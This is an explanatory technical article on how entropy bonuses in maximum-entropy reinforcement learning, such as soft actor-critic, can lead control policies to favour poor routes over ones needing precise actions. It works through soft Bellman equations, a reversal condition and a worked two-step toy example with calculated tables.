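# How entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning can steer control policies away from precise actions

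## What is an entropy bonus, and why is it used in control?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. An entropy bonus is an addition to that reward that grows with the randomness of the agent's choices. Methods that build the bonus into their objective are called maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning. The most widely used MaxEnt method for continuous actions, such as a steering angle or the torque at a robot's joint, is soft actor-critic (SAC). MaxEnt methods do well on the standard simulated benchmarks, but the bonus can hurt performance on tasks where only a narrow range of actions works. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) showed that this harm can remain after training has fully converged.

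### A car on a path

Engineers have long controlled machines without using learning. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes optimal control as traditionally beginning with a mathematical model and an objective, from which the engineer designs a feedback law. Reinforcement learning starts instead from interaction and experience. The two share most of their mathematics, so one example can illustrate both.

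Suppose a car has to follow a winding road. Its *state* s is everything that matters for the next decision: distance from the centre line, heading, speed and the curve ahead. Its *action* a is a steering command between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). The car's physics turns the state and action into the next state s′, perhaps with some randomness from wind or tyre slip. The designer supplies a *reward* r(s, a), say 1 for every step on the road and 0 after the car leaves it. A *policy* π(a|s) gives a probability distribution over actions for each state.

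The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a car that stays on the road forever earns a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A car that leaves the road after 60 steps earns about 45.

The *plain Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Suppose the car is entering a bend, and the policy will steer well afterwards if it still can. A command of 0.3 holds the road, so its plain Q-value is 100. A command of 0 puts the car on a line from which it will slide off 60 steps later, so its plain Q-value is 45. Averaging the Q-values over the policy's own actions gives the value of the state, V(s), and the two quantities feed each other through the Bellman equation:

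Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the state contains all the relevant information, some deterministic policy achieves the highest expected return. Under the ordinary objective, the only reason to act randomly is therefore to find out what works.

### Measuring randomness

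Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a distribution is. For a finite set of actions with probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p ln p

A driver who picks left, straight and right with equal probability has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. A driver who goes straight 98 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between left and right has an entropy of about 0.11. A driver who always goes straight has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

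For continuous actions, an integral over the probability density replaces the sum, and entropy can be negative. A uniform policy on [−1, 1] has density ½ everywhere, so its entropy is −ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible on that interval. In general, a uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative when w is below 1. A negative entropy means only that the policy is concentrated. Steering uniformly within a band of width 0.2 gives an entropy of ln 0.2, or about −1.61, and a band of width 0.02 gives about −3.91. Halving the width always lowers the entropy by about 0.69, however narrow the band already is, and a perfectly deterministic policy has entropy minus infinity.

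### Adding entropy to the objective

The maximum-entropy objective adds the policy's entropy in every visited state to the reward:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The sum runs over time steps t, and H(π(·|sₜ)) is the entropy of the policy's action distribution in state sₜ. The *temperature* α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. At α = 0, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. At α = 0.2, narrowing the steering band from the full range to a width of 0.2 reduces the bonus by 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.46 per step, nearly half the reward for staying on the road. The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten.

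The values change along with the objective. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, define the *soft Q-value* as the expected return after an action plus α times the discounted entropy of the policy in all later states. The entropy of the current state stays out, since by then the agent has already picked its action. For the best policy under the new objective, the soft Q-value satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

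Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = α ln ∫ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) da

The first line has the same form as before. The second computes a softened maximum by integrating over all actions. As α shrinks towards zero, the largest Q-value dominates the integral and V_soft approaches the ordinary maximum. When α is larger, every reasonably good action contributes. If all actions in [−1, 1] have the same soft Q-value of 10, the soft value of the state is 10 + α ln 2, which is the shared Q-value plus the bonus for choosing uniformly.

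The policy that attains this value is the Boltzmann policy, which physicists would recognise as the distribution of a system's states at a given temperature:

π(a|s) = exp( (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)) / α )

Subtracting V_soft makes the probabilities integrate to one. In a given state, the best policy π maximises the average of Q_soft − α ln π. For any π, that average equals V_soft minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to the Boltzmann policy. This divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they coincide, so any policy other than the Boltzmann policy gives a lower average. A policy that is Boltzmann in every state, with respect to its own soft Q-values, is the *MaxEnt-optimal policy*.

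Suppose the soft Q-value falls off from its peak as k times the square of the steering error. The Boltzmann policy is then a bell curve (ignoring the limits at ±1) with standard deviation √(α/(2k)). With α = 1, the standard deviation is 0.1 on a sharp bend where k = 50 and 0.5 on a gentle stretch where k = 2. Lowering α to 0.04 shrinks these to 0.02 and 0.1. The policy spreads out more where errors reduce the Q-value less, as a designer would hope.

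An algorithm can use entropy in two ways. It can include entropy in the value estimates as an *entropy reward*, which raises the estimated value of later states where the policy can be more random. It can also add entropy only when it updates the policy. This *actor entropy term* makes the policy more random in the current state without changing the value estimates. Haarnoja and colleagues made the same distinction in 2017, contrasting their objective with earlier methods that raise entropy at the current step but do not aim for states where entropy will be high later. They considered aiming for such states an advantage.

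### From taxi routes to robot controllers

The framework began as a way to predict human behavior. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and used them to infer the drivers' preferences, such as which road types and turns they favored. Many distributions over routes fit such data equally well. The researchers chose the one with the highest entropy, reasoning that it assumes nothing beyond the evidence. In the resulting model, routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

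They illustrated the consequence with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road and then split. The maximum-entropy model sends a third of the traffic down each route, so the shared road gets two thirds. A model that chooses each action by the best route still available sends half the traffic down the shared road. The maximum-entropy model gives more weight to the branch with more ways to continue, which is a reasonable guess about a driver whose reasons are partly unknown. On held-out trips, its most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8 per cent of the distance, against 77.3 per cent for the action-by-action model.

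In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) extended the idea to worlds with random outcomes, where an agent cannot know the next state before it acts. Their solution is a soft Bellman recursion, which becomes the standard algorithm for optimal control if its softened maximum is replaced with an ordinary one. They also proved that the resulting distribution minimises a predictor's worst-case logarithmic error. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), developed the theory at greater length. In one of the 2010 experiments, the method inferred a cost function from five noisy demonstrations of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. The controller that then flew the helicopter was optimal for that cost and did not use entropy.

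Soft Q-learning, the 2017 algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, made entropy part of the goal. Earlier work had also done this, mostly with small tables of states or simple families of policies, but soft Q-learning used neural networks and continuous actions. It was designed to learn every good way of doing a task, so that the result could serve as a starting point for more specialised training. Drawing actions from a Boltzmann policy of arbitrary shape was difficult, and the algorithm needed a separate sampling network to do it. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by restricting the policy to a simple family, and a revised version followed the same year.

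### How SAC and PPO learn

SAC simultaneously trains an *actor* network, which is the policy, and *critic* networks, which estimate soft Q-values. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the revised version in full. In this version, the agent acts, stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory of up to a million entries, and after each step learns from a random batch of 256 stored transitions.

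For each transition in the batch, the algorithm samples a fresh action a′ from the current actor in the next state and forms a target:

r + γ ( min(Q₁, Q₂)(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′) )

The entropy bonus enters the critics' target through the term −ln π(a′|s′), a one-sample estimate of the policy's entropy in the next state. Training then moves each critic's estimate towards this target. The algorithm uses two critics because training the actor to maximize Q-values also pushes it towards actions that a critic overrates. Taking the lower of two independently trained estimates counters this bias. The targets are computed with slowly updated copies of the critics, so that the critics' latest errors don't feed straight back into their own training.

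The actor outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian for each state. The algorithm samples from it and passes the sample through the function tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and corrects the probability density to match. It then adjusts the actor to minimise the average of α ln π(a|s) − Q(s, a). This brings the actor as close to the Boltzmann policy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the family of squashed Gaussians allows. If swerving left and swerving right around an obstacle are equally good, the Boltzmann policy has two separate peaks, which a single bell curve cannot reproduce. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the idealised procedure converges to the best policy within the chosen family for finite action sets and exact updates, but this guarantee does not hold with neural networks.

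The user can choose a fixed temperature α for each task, or the algorithm can tune it automatically. Automatic tuning raises α when the policy's average entropy is below a *target entropy* and lowers it when the average is above. Entropy can still vary between states. After training, users commonly apply the mean action instead of sampling.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is on-policy, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines as improving the same policy that generates the data. SAC, by contrast, is off-policy and can reuse old experience. PPO runs the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and shifts probability towards the better ones. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability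 by more than about 20 per cent in one round. PPO then collects fresh data.

PPO users can add an optional entropy term to the policy's loss, but the value function learns from task rewards alone, with no reward for entropy. Schulman and colleagues used no entropy bonus in their comparison on simulated robots.

### The case for the bonus

The most common argument for an entropy bonus is that it encourages exploration. An agent that settles early on one way of driving collects no evidence about the others, and the bonus keeps it trying actions that look nearly as good. Haarnoja and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale, which acts as an inverse temperature, on a simulated four-legged ant. The policy stayed almost uniform and failed to learn the task when rewards were small. When they were large, it learned quickly but became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution.

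They also compared SAC with a deterministic variant on a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, running each five times. SAC's results were similar across runs, while the variant's varied widely. The variant dropped the random policy, the actor entropy term and the entropy reward all at once, so the comparison is decent evidence that the three help in combination, but it doesn't show which of them made the difference.

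A related argument is that entropy can make policies easier to optimise. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) randomly perturbed policies to map how performance changes around them, and found that the objective is hard to optimise even with exact gradients. Their qualitative results suggest that in some of the environments they studied, but not all, a more random policy smoothed the objective, connecting separate local optima and allowing larger learning steps.

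The remaining argument for an entropy bonus is that a policy which has learned to do its task in many slightly different ways should be more robust to disturbances. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot on flat ground for about two hours, after which it walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. They attributed this to entropy maximisation, but did not report results for a matching robot trained without it.

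Exploration and smoothing both help the learner reach a good policy. A temperature that starts high and falls to zero would provide both and leave the final objective as the designer wrote it. Of these arguments, only robustness is a reason to keep the bonus after learning ends. SAC with a fixed positive temperature does keep it, so it converges towards the MaxEnt-optimal policy, or the closest policy the actor can represent, which need not have the highest return. Taking the mean action at the end removes the sampling noise and usually scores better, but, as Haarnoja and colleagues noted in their first paper on SAC, the mean action does not necessarily maximise return either.

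## How can soft Q-values rank actions differently from plain Q-values?

One reason the mean action can be wrong is the way the soft Q-value combines return with entropy.

### Return plus later entropy

The soft Q-value of a policy π is the sum of two parts:

Q_soft(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α S(s, a)

S(s, a) = E[ γ H(π(·|s₁)) + γ² H(π(·|s₂)) + … ]

Here Q(s, a) is the plain Q-value, and S(s, a) is the *later entropy*, counted from the next state, s₁. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network for each part. Both parts describe the same policy, so the plain Q-value already reflects any return the policy loses through its later randomness.

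For two actions a and b in the same state, the difference in soft Q-value is

Q_soft(s, a) − Q_soft(s, b) = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] + α [S(s, a) − S(s, b)]

If both actions lead to the same later entropy, the second bracket is zero and the two rankings agree at any temperature. If a has the higher return, soft Q-values rank b above a only when α times the extra later entropy from b exceeds the difference in return.

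### Spreading a policy and re-ranking its actions

The entropy of the current state matters only when the agent chooses its policy, and there its effect is limited. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, describe the Boltzmann policy as the counterpart of always taking the action with the highest Q-value. With the Q-values held fixed, the ratio of two actions' probabilities under it is

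π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / α )

Suppose action a has a Q-value of 10 and action b has a Q-value of 9. At α = 0.2, a is about 148 times as likely as b. At α = 1 the ratio is 2.7, and at α = 10 it is 1.1. The ratio never falls below 1, so the action with the highest Q-value is still the most likely.

That guarantee applies to single actions, not to regions of the action range. Suppose steering commands in a band of width 0.02 have a Q-value of 10, and all other commands between −1 and 1 have a Q-value of 9. At α = 1, the probability density is 2.7 times as high inside the band as outside, but the band receives less than 3 per cent of the total probability because it is so narrow. A single bell curve fitted to this policy would cover the broad region, and its mean may lie outside the band. So the actor entropy term can harm the policy by itself if the temperature is too high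 for the differences in Q-value. But the right actions still have the highest Q-values, and lowering the temperature in that state brings the policy back to them.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, make the same distinction between the actor entropy term and the entropy reward, in that only the entropy reward can favour some actions over others. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, give the two terms independent coefficients, so a designer can keep the actor entropy term and set the entropy reward to zero.

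*Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) gives a small example that isolates the effect of the entropy reward. An agent at a junction can go straight to the end, or it can go to a second state that offers n actions, all of which lead to the end. Every route earns the same reward. The plain Q-values are therefore equal, and an agent with only an actor entropy term would go each way half the time. Under the full MaxEnt objective, the soft Q-value of going to the second state is α ln n higher, so the agent goes straight to the end with probability only 1/(n + 1), or 10 per cent when n is nine. Ziebart's three-route road example is the case n = 2.

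Mohammadpour and colleagues call this pull a "gravitation towards regularization" and note that the Bellman equation propagates it back to every state from which the agent can reach the larger set of actions. The pull is harmless in their example because the returns are equal, and it may even be accurate in a model of taxi drivers. It becomes a problem when the route with more options has the lower return.

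### The reversal condition

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with the same immediate reward. The precise action leads to a *critical state*, one in which only a small part of the action range earns a high return. There, actions in a band of width w earn a return of R_good, and all others earn a lower return, R_miss. The poor action leads to a state where every action in the full range, of width W, earns the same return R_poor, which is lower than R_good. For simplicity, the agent makes no further choices after the second action.

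The softened maximum from the soft Bellman equation gives the value of each state. Zhang and colleagues use the same two-interval form in their proofs:

V_precise = α ln( w exp(R_good/α) + (W − w) exp(R_miss/α) )

V_poor = α ln( W exp(R_poor/α) ) = R_poor + α ln W

If misses are so costly that the second term in V_precise is negligible, V_precise simplifies to R_good + α ln w. Subtracting gives

V_poor − V_precise = α ln(W/w) − (R_good − R_poor)

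The poor action therefore has the higher soft Q-value whenever

R_good − R_poor < α ln(W/w)

The left side is the return the agent loses by taking the poor route, and the right side is the entropy bonus it loses by being precise. Discounting scales both sides equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The widths enter only as a ratio, so the units of the action don't affect it either.

The ranking can reverse only if a miss leads to a worse outcome than the poor route. If a miss in the critical state led to R_poor and nothing worse, every action in that state would be at least as good as every action on the poor route. The agent could also act just as randomly in the critical state as on the poor route, so the precise route could never rank below the poor one.

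With such misses, a reversal is possible at any positive temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that whenever some actions in the critical state fall short of the best one, the poor route ranks first if its return lies in a certain interval just below R_good. In the simplified case above, this interval has width α ln(W/w). Lowering the temperature narrows it, so a given poor route's return is less likely to fall inside.

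### Action dimensions

Suppose the return gap is 2, the temperature is 0.2, and the critical state requires one command to stay within a tenth of its range. This restriction reduces the entropy bonus by 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46, which is much less than the return gap, so the precise action keeps the higher soft Q-value. With a single command, the order would reverse only if the successful band were narrower than 1/22,000 of the range.

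Most robots have several motors, though, and the fractions for each motor multiply. If two commands each have to stay within a tenth of their range, only a hundredth of the joint actions succeed. With five commands, only one action in 100,000 does. The logarithm turns these products into sums, so each additional command that must stay within a tenth of its range adds another 0.46.

| Commands that need a tenth of their range | Entropy bonus given up | Lead of the precise route in soft value | Odds of the precise action against the poor one |
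|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.54 | 2,200 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 220 to 1 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0.62 | 22 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 0.16 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1 to 4.5 |

Ignoring discounting, these are the odds under the Boltzmann policy. Each extra command divides them by ten while the return gap stays at 2, and the fifth command reverses the ranking. With five commands, this happens even if a miss returns only about 0.05 less than the poor route.

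Commands that need no precision on either route add the same entropy to both and cancel out. Whether a robot with twenty joints has a problem therefore depends on how many of them must be precise at once, and how precise, rather than on the total number of joints.

SAC's actor makes the comparison somewhat worse for the precise route, because a bell curve cannot fill a band evenly and stop at its edges. If the edges lie three standard deviations from the mean, the entropy is 0.37 below that of a uniform distribution over the band. At α = 0.2, this reduces the entropy bonus by another 0.07 per command, which is enough to reverse the order with four commands. The poor route has no comparable loss, because a squashed Gaussian can come very close to uniform over the full range.

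### Duration

Entropy bonuses add up over successive steps as they do over dimensions. If a manoeuvre requires one command to stay within a tenth of its range for five steps in a row, and the alternative allows any command for those steps, the alternative's entropy bonus is again larger by about 2.3, or slightly less after discounting. An extra return of 2 at the end of the precise manoeuvre isn't enough to make up the difference.

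Entropy bonuses can add up to a large total over long periods. For an agent with A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Asad and colleagues give an upper bound on soft values of (1 + α ln A)/(1 − γ). With ten actions, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 146, of which entropy accounts for 46. A bonus that is small compared with the reward for one step can therefore add up to more than a large one-off reward or penalty.

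Driving for longer does not help the lower-reward route if the gaps in return and entropy bonus both grow in proportion to the length of the drive. For example, a car might cross a valley by a narrow causeway or a gravel plain. The causeway earns 1 per step but requires steering within a band of width 0.1, and a miss puts the car in the water, with a large penalty. The plain earns 0.45 per step with any steering between −1 and 1. Compared with the causeway, the plain gives 0.55 less reward per step but 0.2 × ln 20 = 0.60 more entropy bonus. Over an endless drive with γ = 0.99, the causeway returns 100 and the plain 45, but their soft values are about 54 and 59. If the plain earned only 0.35 per step, the causeway would rank first however long the drive.

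A grid experiment by Mohammadpour and colleagues shows the combined effect of the number of actions and the duration. The agent starts in one corner of an n-dimensional grid and must reach the opposite corner, moving one cell at a time in any of 2n directions. It receives a reward of −1 per step until it arrives. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, the expected time to reach the goal became very large above six dimensions. This is consistent with the entropy bonus for choosing directions uniformly, which first exceeds the step penalty in seven dimensions. The bonus is 0.4 × ln 12 = 0.99 per step in six dimensions and 0.4 × ln 14 = 1.06 in seven.

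### Why hopeless states can score well

Actions usually make some difference, but after an unrecoverable error they often make none, as in the state on the poor route. A drone that has tipped too far, for example, will hit the ground whatever its motors do. Zhang and colleagues say that in such states all available actions lead to similarly poor outcomes while the agent keeps collecting entropy benefits.

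In a critical state, high return and high entropy conflict, because a more random policy puts more probability on actions that fail. But when every action has the same soft Q-value, the agent can act uniformly at random and receive the largest possible entropy bonus without lowering its expected soft Q-value.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) gives the matching limit for states where failure is still avoidable. An action is viable if the agent can avoid failure indefinitely after taking it. A policy that is certain to stay safe can choose only viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there. If two of 20 actions are viable, the limit is ln 2 = 0.69. An agent that can no longer avoid failure can choose among all 20, so its entropy can reach ln 20 = 3.0. Massiani and colleagues apply the limit to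 problems that forbid failure or penalise it heavily, where a preference for states with many viable actions can keep an agent away from danger.

Whether a doomed state scores well depends partly on what happens after the failure, because the agent collects the entropy bonus only while it continues to act. If the episode ends at failure, a doomed agent has little time to collect the bonus. Massiani and colleagues similarly note that, in their setting, preventing the agent from collecting entropy after a failure further penalizes failure.

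The requirement about misses applies here too. Suppose the drone is in a critical state, and any wrong command would put it in the same doomed state that it could have entered one step earlier. The critical state then cannot have a lower soft value than the doomed state as long as flying earns at least as much reward per step as falling, since the agent could make the error one step later. A precise command still has the highest soft Q-value. But entropy can ruin the flight by spreading the policy over the much larger set of wrong commands.

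The ranking can reverse only if the early error loses less reward than a miss in the critical state, which is plausible in many control tasks. A car that drifts wide well before a bend may only lose its tracking reward, but one that enters the bend on the fast line and steers slightly wrong may hit the barrier. Likewise, in the standard six-state example of the reversal, the penalty for missing on the good route is much larger than the penalty for taking the bad route.

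### A property of the optimum

These calculations involved no learning. They used exact values, known consequences for every action, and the optimal policy for the MaxEnt objective, so more exploration would not change the order of the two routes. More data may help an agent that has never found the narrow band in a critical state. But if the reversal condition holds, an agent that has found the band and estimated both soft values correctly will still prefer the poor route, and better estimates would make that preference more reliable.

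One way to tell the two problems apart is to train a plain critic alongside SAC's soft critic, as Zhang and colleagues do, using the same stored transitions and policy. Their targets then differ only in the entropy term. If the plain critic gives the precise action the higher value and the soft critic does not, the data were good enough to identify the better action, and the entropy reward is the likely cause of the disagreement.

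*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) studies how much return the MaxEnt-optimal policy loses compared with the best policy, in problems with finitely many states and actions. A short argument limits this loss. The MaxEnt-optimal policy scores at least as high on the regularised objective as the policy with the highest return, so it must gain at least as much in weighted entropy as it loses in return. Entropy over A actions is at most ln A, so the average loss per step is at most α ln A. For ten actions and α = 0.2 this is 0.46, which is also the entropy bonus lost by keeping one command within a tenth of its range.

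Müller and Cayci also show that the loss eventually shrinks much faster than this bound as α falls, roughly as exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is a positive constant that depends on the problem. In a finite problem, soft Q-values rank the best actions above the worse ones once the temperature is low enough. The remaining loss comes from sampling worse actions, and the probability of doing so falls exponentially as α falls. But with continuous actions, no positive temperature is safe for every task, because W/w has no upper limit and a task can always require a band narrow enough to satisfy the reversal condition.

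SAC can also tune α automatically, and Zhan and colleagues note that the usual target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions. For a single command between −1 and 1, the target is therefore −1, which is the entropy of acting uniformly over a band of width 0.37, or 18 per cent of the range. Acting uniformly over a tenth of the range gives an entropy of −1.61. If a task needed that much precision in most states, a policy that provided it would fall below the target on average, and the tuning rule would raise α, which by the reversal condition makes the poor routes more attractive.

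## What does the simplest example show?

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a problem of two steps and six states. Readers can solve it by hand, which lets them separate the effect of the MaxEnt objective from the effect of SAC's approximations and check how much the numbers can change before the reversal disappears.

### Two steps, six states

An episode begins in a start state, where the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. Any negative number leads to a good state, and zero or any positive number leads to a bad state. The agent then picks a second number from the same range, and the episode ends in one of three terminal states:

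| Second state | Second action | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | From −0.1 to 0.1 | 1 |
| Good | Anything else | −20 |
| Bad | Anything | −1 |

The example has no other rewards and no randomness in its transitions. The discount factor γ is 0.99 and the temperature α is 1. The best plan is to pick any negative number and then a number close to zero, which earns a reward of 1 every time. Only the second choice requires precision, so the good state is the critical state.

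### The two soft Q-values

No steps follow the second action, so its soft Q-value is just the terminal reward. The softened maximum then gives the value of each second state:

V_soft(good) = ln( 0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰ ) = −0.609

V_soft(bad) = ln( 2 e⁻¹ ) = −0.307

The numbers 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the action ranges. Multiplying by γ gives the first action a soft Q-value of −0.603 if it is negative and −0.304 otherwise, so the bad side's value is higher by 0.30.

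The bad side's lead in these values comes from entropy. In plain Q-values, which count only return, the good side is ahead by 1.98, at 0.99 against −0.99. But a policy confined to the successful band has an entropy of ln 0.2 = −1.61, while a uniform policy in the bad state has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. After discounting, that difference gives the bad side an advantage of 2.28, which is larger than the good side's lead in return.

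In the slides for their paper, Zhang and colleagues state only that the MaxEnt-optimal policy gives the bad half of the range more probability than the good half. The size of the difference can be calculated from their two soft Q-values. The halves are equally wide, so the odds of choosing the bad half are e^0.30, or about 1.35 to 1. By this calculation, the exact optimal policy goes the wrong way 57 per cent of the time. Its average terminal reward is about −0.15, whereas the maximum is 1 and choosing between the two routes by coin toss would average 0.

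Some of this loss would occur even without an entropy reward. If the agent used only the actor entropy term at the same temperature, its odds of choosing each action would depend on the plain Q-values, and it would go the wrong way about 12 per cent of the time. Adding entropy to the value estimates raises that to 57 per cent.

The best policy that always goes the right way earns the full reward every time, but it scores only −0.60 on the objective. The best policy that always goes the wrong way scores −0.30. A policy that picks the first number uniformly from the whole range scores 0.24, close to the exact optimal policy's 0.25. All four scores include the entropy of the first choice.

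### From the exact policy to a bell curve

Zhang and colleagues also trained SAC on the problem, and the mean of its policy in the start state settled in the middle of the wrong half. But SAC had learned the precise second action. In the good state, its bell curve had a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.027 before squashing, so nearly all its actions fell inside the band. A separate critic trained without entropy also gave the good side a higher value. A lack of exploration therefore does not explain why SAC favored the wrong half.

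SAC's preference for the bad side was stronger than the exact solution implies, partly because of the −20 penalty. In the exact calculation, the penalty barely matters, because the Boltzmann policy misses the band only about seven times in a billion. A bell curve has tails that extend past the band. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the band's edges would be two standard deviations from the centre, and the agent would miss about 4.6 per cent of the time. Since a miss earns 21 less than a hit, this would reduce the average reward by almost 1. The actor therefore has to concentrate well inside the band. The fitted curve misses only about once in 1,600 attempts, but its entropy is −2.19, compared with −1.61 for a policy that fills the band evenly.

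Using the fitted policies, Zhang and colleagues report soft Q-values of −1.696 for the good side and −0.485 for the bad side. Applying the standard entropy formula for a squashed Gaussian to their reported means and standard deviations gives about −1.19 and −0.31. Both calculations rank the bad side higher, with gaps of 1.21 and 0.88, compared with 0.30 in the exact solution. A Boltzmann policy based on these gaps would choose the bad side 77 or 71 per cent of the time.

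The bell curve also matters in the start state. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) explains that the Kullback–Leibler divergence SAC minimises is "mode-seeking", so when the Boltzmann policy has several peaks, a single bell curve tends to settle on one of them. The opposite direction of the divergence is "mass-covering" and spreads the curve over all the peaks and the poor actions between them. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021) compared the two directions in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* and found that in small problems with continuous actions, the mode-seeking version could converge faster but sometimes stopped at a poor local solution. They found little difference on standard benchmarks, and they suspect the Boltzmann policies there mostly have one peak.

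In the toy problem, the exact Boltzmann policy's density is a single step, 0.43 on the left half and 0.57 on the right, with no separate peaks. A squashed Gaussian fits this reasonably well with a broad curve centred near 0.10, and the direction of the divergence makes almost no difference. Samples from that curve are calculated to go the wrong way about 55 per cent of the time, slightly less often than samples from the exact policy. Fitting the curve to the reported soft Q-values instead moves the centre to about 0.37 and raises the share of wrong-way samples to roughly 70 per cent.

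The bell curve does much more harm when the agent takes the mean action than when it samples. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC by taking the mean of the policy in each state, and in this example any mean above zero leads to the bad state. A curve with 57 per cent of its probability above zero therefore fails in every episode, with a reward of −1. Zhang and colleagues write that SAC leads almost all trajectories to that reward. This is consistent with taking the mean action, whereas sampling from a well-fitted curve would send a sizeable minority the right way. The trained policy may also differ from the best fit, because SAC's actor learns from the slope of the critic network. A perfect step has no slope except at the jump, so the result depends on how the network smooths it.

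A more flexible policy would fix the approximation but not change the ranking. *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proposes removing the actor and drawing actions directly from the Boltzmann distribution. Even a perfect sampler would go the wrong way 57 per cent of the time on this problem.

### What PPO learns

Zhang and colleagues ran PPO without an entropy bonus, and it converged to the good side. Once the agent reliably hits the band, the good side returns 0.99 and the bad side −0.99, so each update favours negative numbers.

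At the start of training, though, the good route is worse than the bad one. An agent that picks its second number uniformly hits the band a tenth of the time and earns an average of −17.9 in the good state, far below the −1 available in the bad state. The good route is better only when the agent hits the band more than 19 times in 21, or about 90 per cent of the time. Until then, plain Q-values are higher for the bad side too. PPO therefore had to learn the second action while choosing the good state still gave a lower average reward, and it did so without an entropy bonus.

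### How much the result depends on the numbers

Ignoring the negligible misses, the two sides have equal soft values when

1 + α ln 0.2 = −1 + α ln 2

which gives α = 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. The bad side ranks first only above this temperature, and the example uses 1. Solving the problem exactly at other temperatures gives the following results, which are calculations and not experiments:

| Temperature α | Soft Q, good side | Soft Q, bad side | Share going the wrong way | Average terminal reward |
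|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.85 | 0.05% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.65 | 16% | 0.69 |
| 0.87 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 57% | −0.15 |
| 2 | −2.20 | 0.38 | 78% | −0.57 |

The exact policy goes the right way 1,999 times in 2,000 at α = 0.2, the fixed temperature that Zhang and colleagues list for their SAC experiments on vehicles and robots. The share of errors changes gradually with temperature, but the mean action changes abruptly. Just below the reversal temperature, a bell curve fitted to the exact values has its mean in the correct half, so taking the mean would remove all the errors, whereas just above that temperature it would make every episode fail.

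Restricting the policy to bell curves in the second step lowers the reversal temperature to about 0.73, because a bell curve loses more entropy when it is narrowed to stay inside the band. That is still well above α = 0.2, so no reversal occurs at that setting.

With exact policies, widening the successful band from 0.2 to more than 0.27 also restores the correct order at α = 1, as does lowering the reward on the bad side from −1 to below −1.30. Any miss penalty worse than about −2.24 produces the reversal, so −20 is far larger than necessary when the policies are exact.

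Automatic temperature tuning would probably solve the problem too. An exact policy that always takes the right route has an entropy of 0 in the first step and −1.61 in the second. Its average of −0.80 is above the usual target of −1, and any more random policy has a higher average. The tuning rule would therefore keep lowering α until α fell below the reversal temperature. Bell curves have lower entropy, but their average at α = 0.5 is still about −0.3, so the rule would lower α further.

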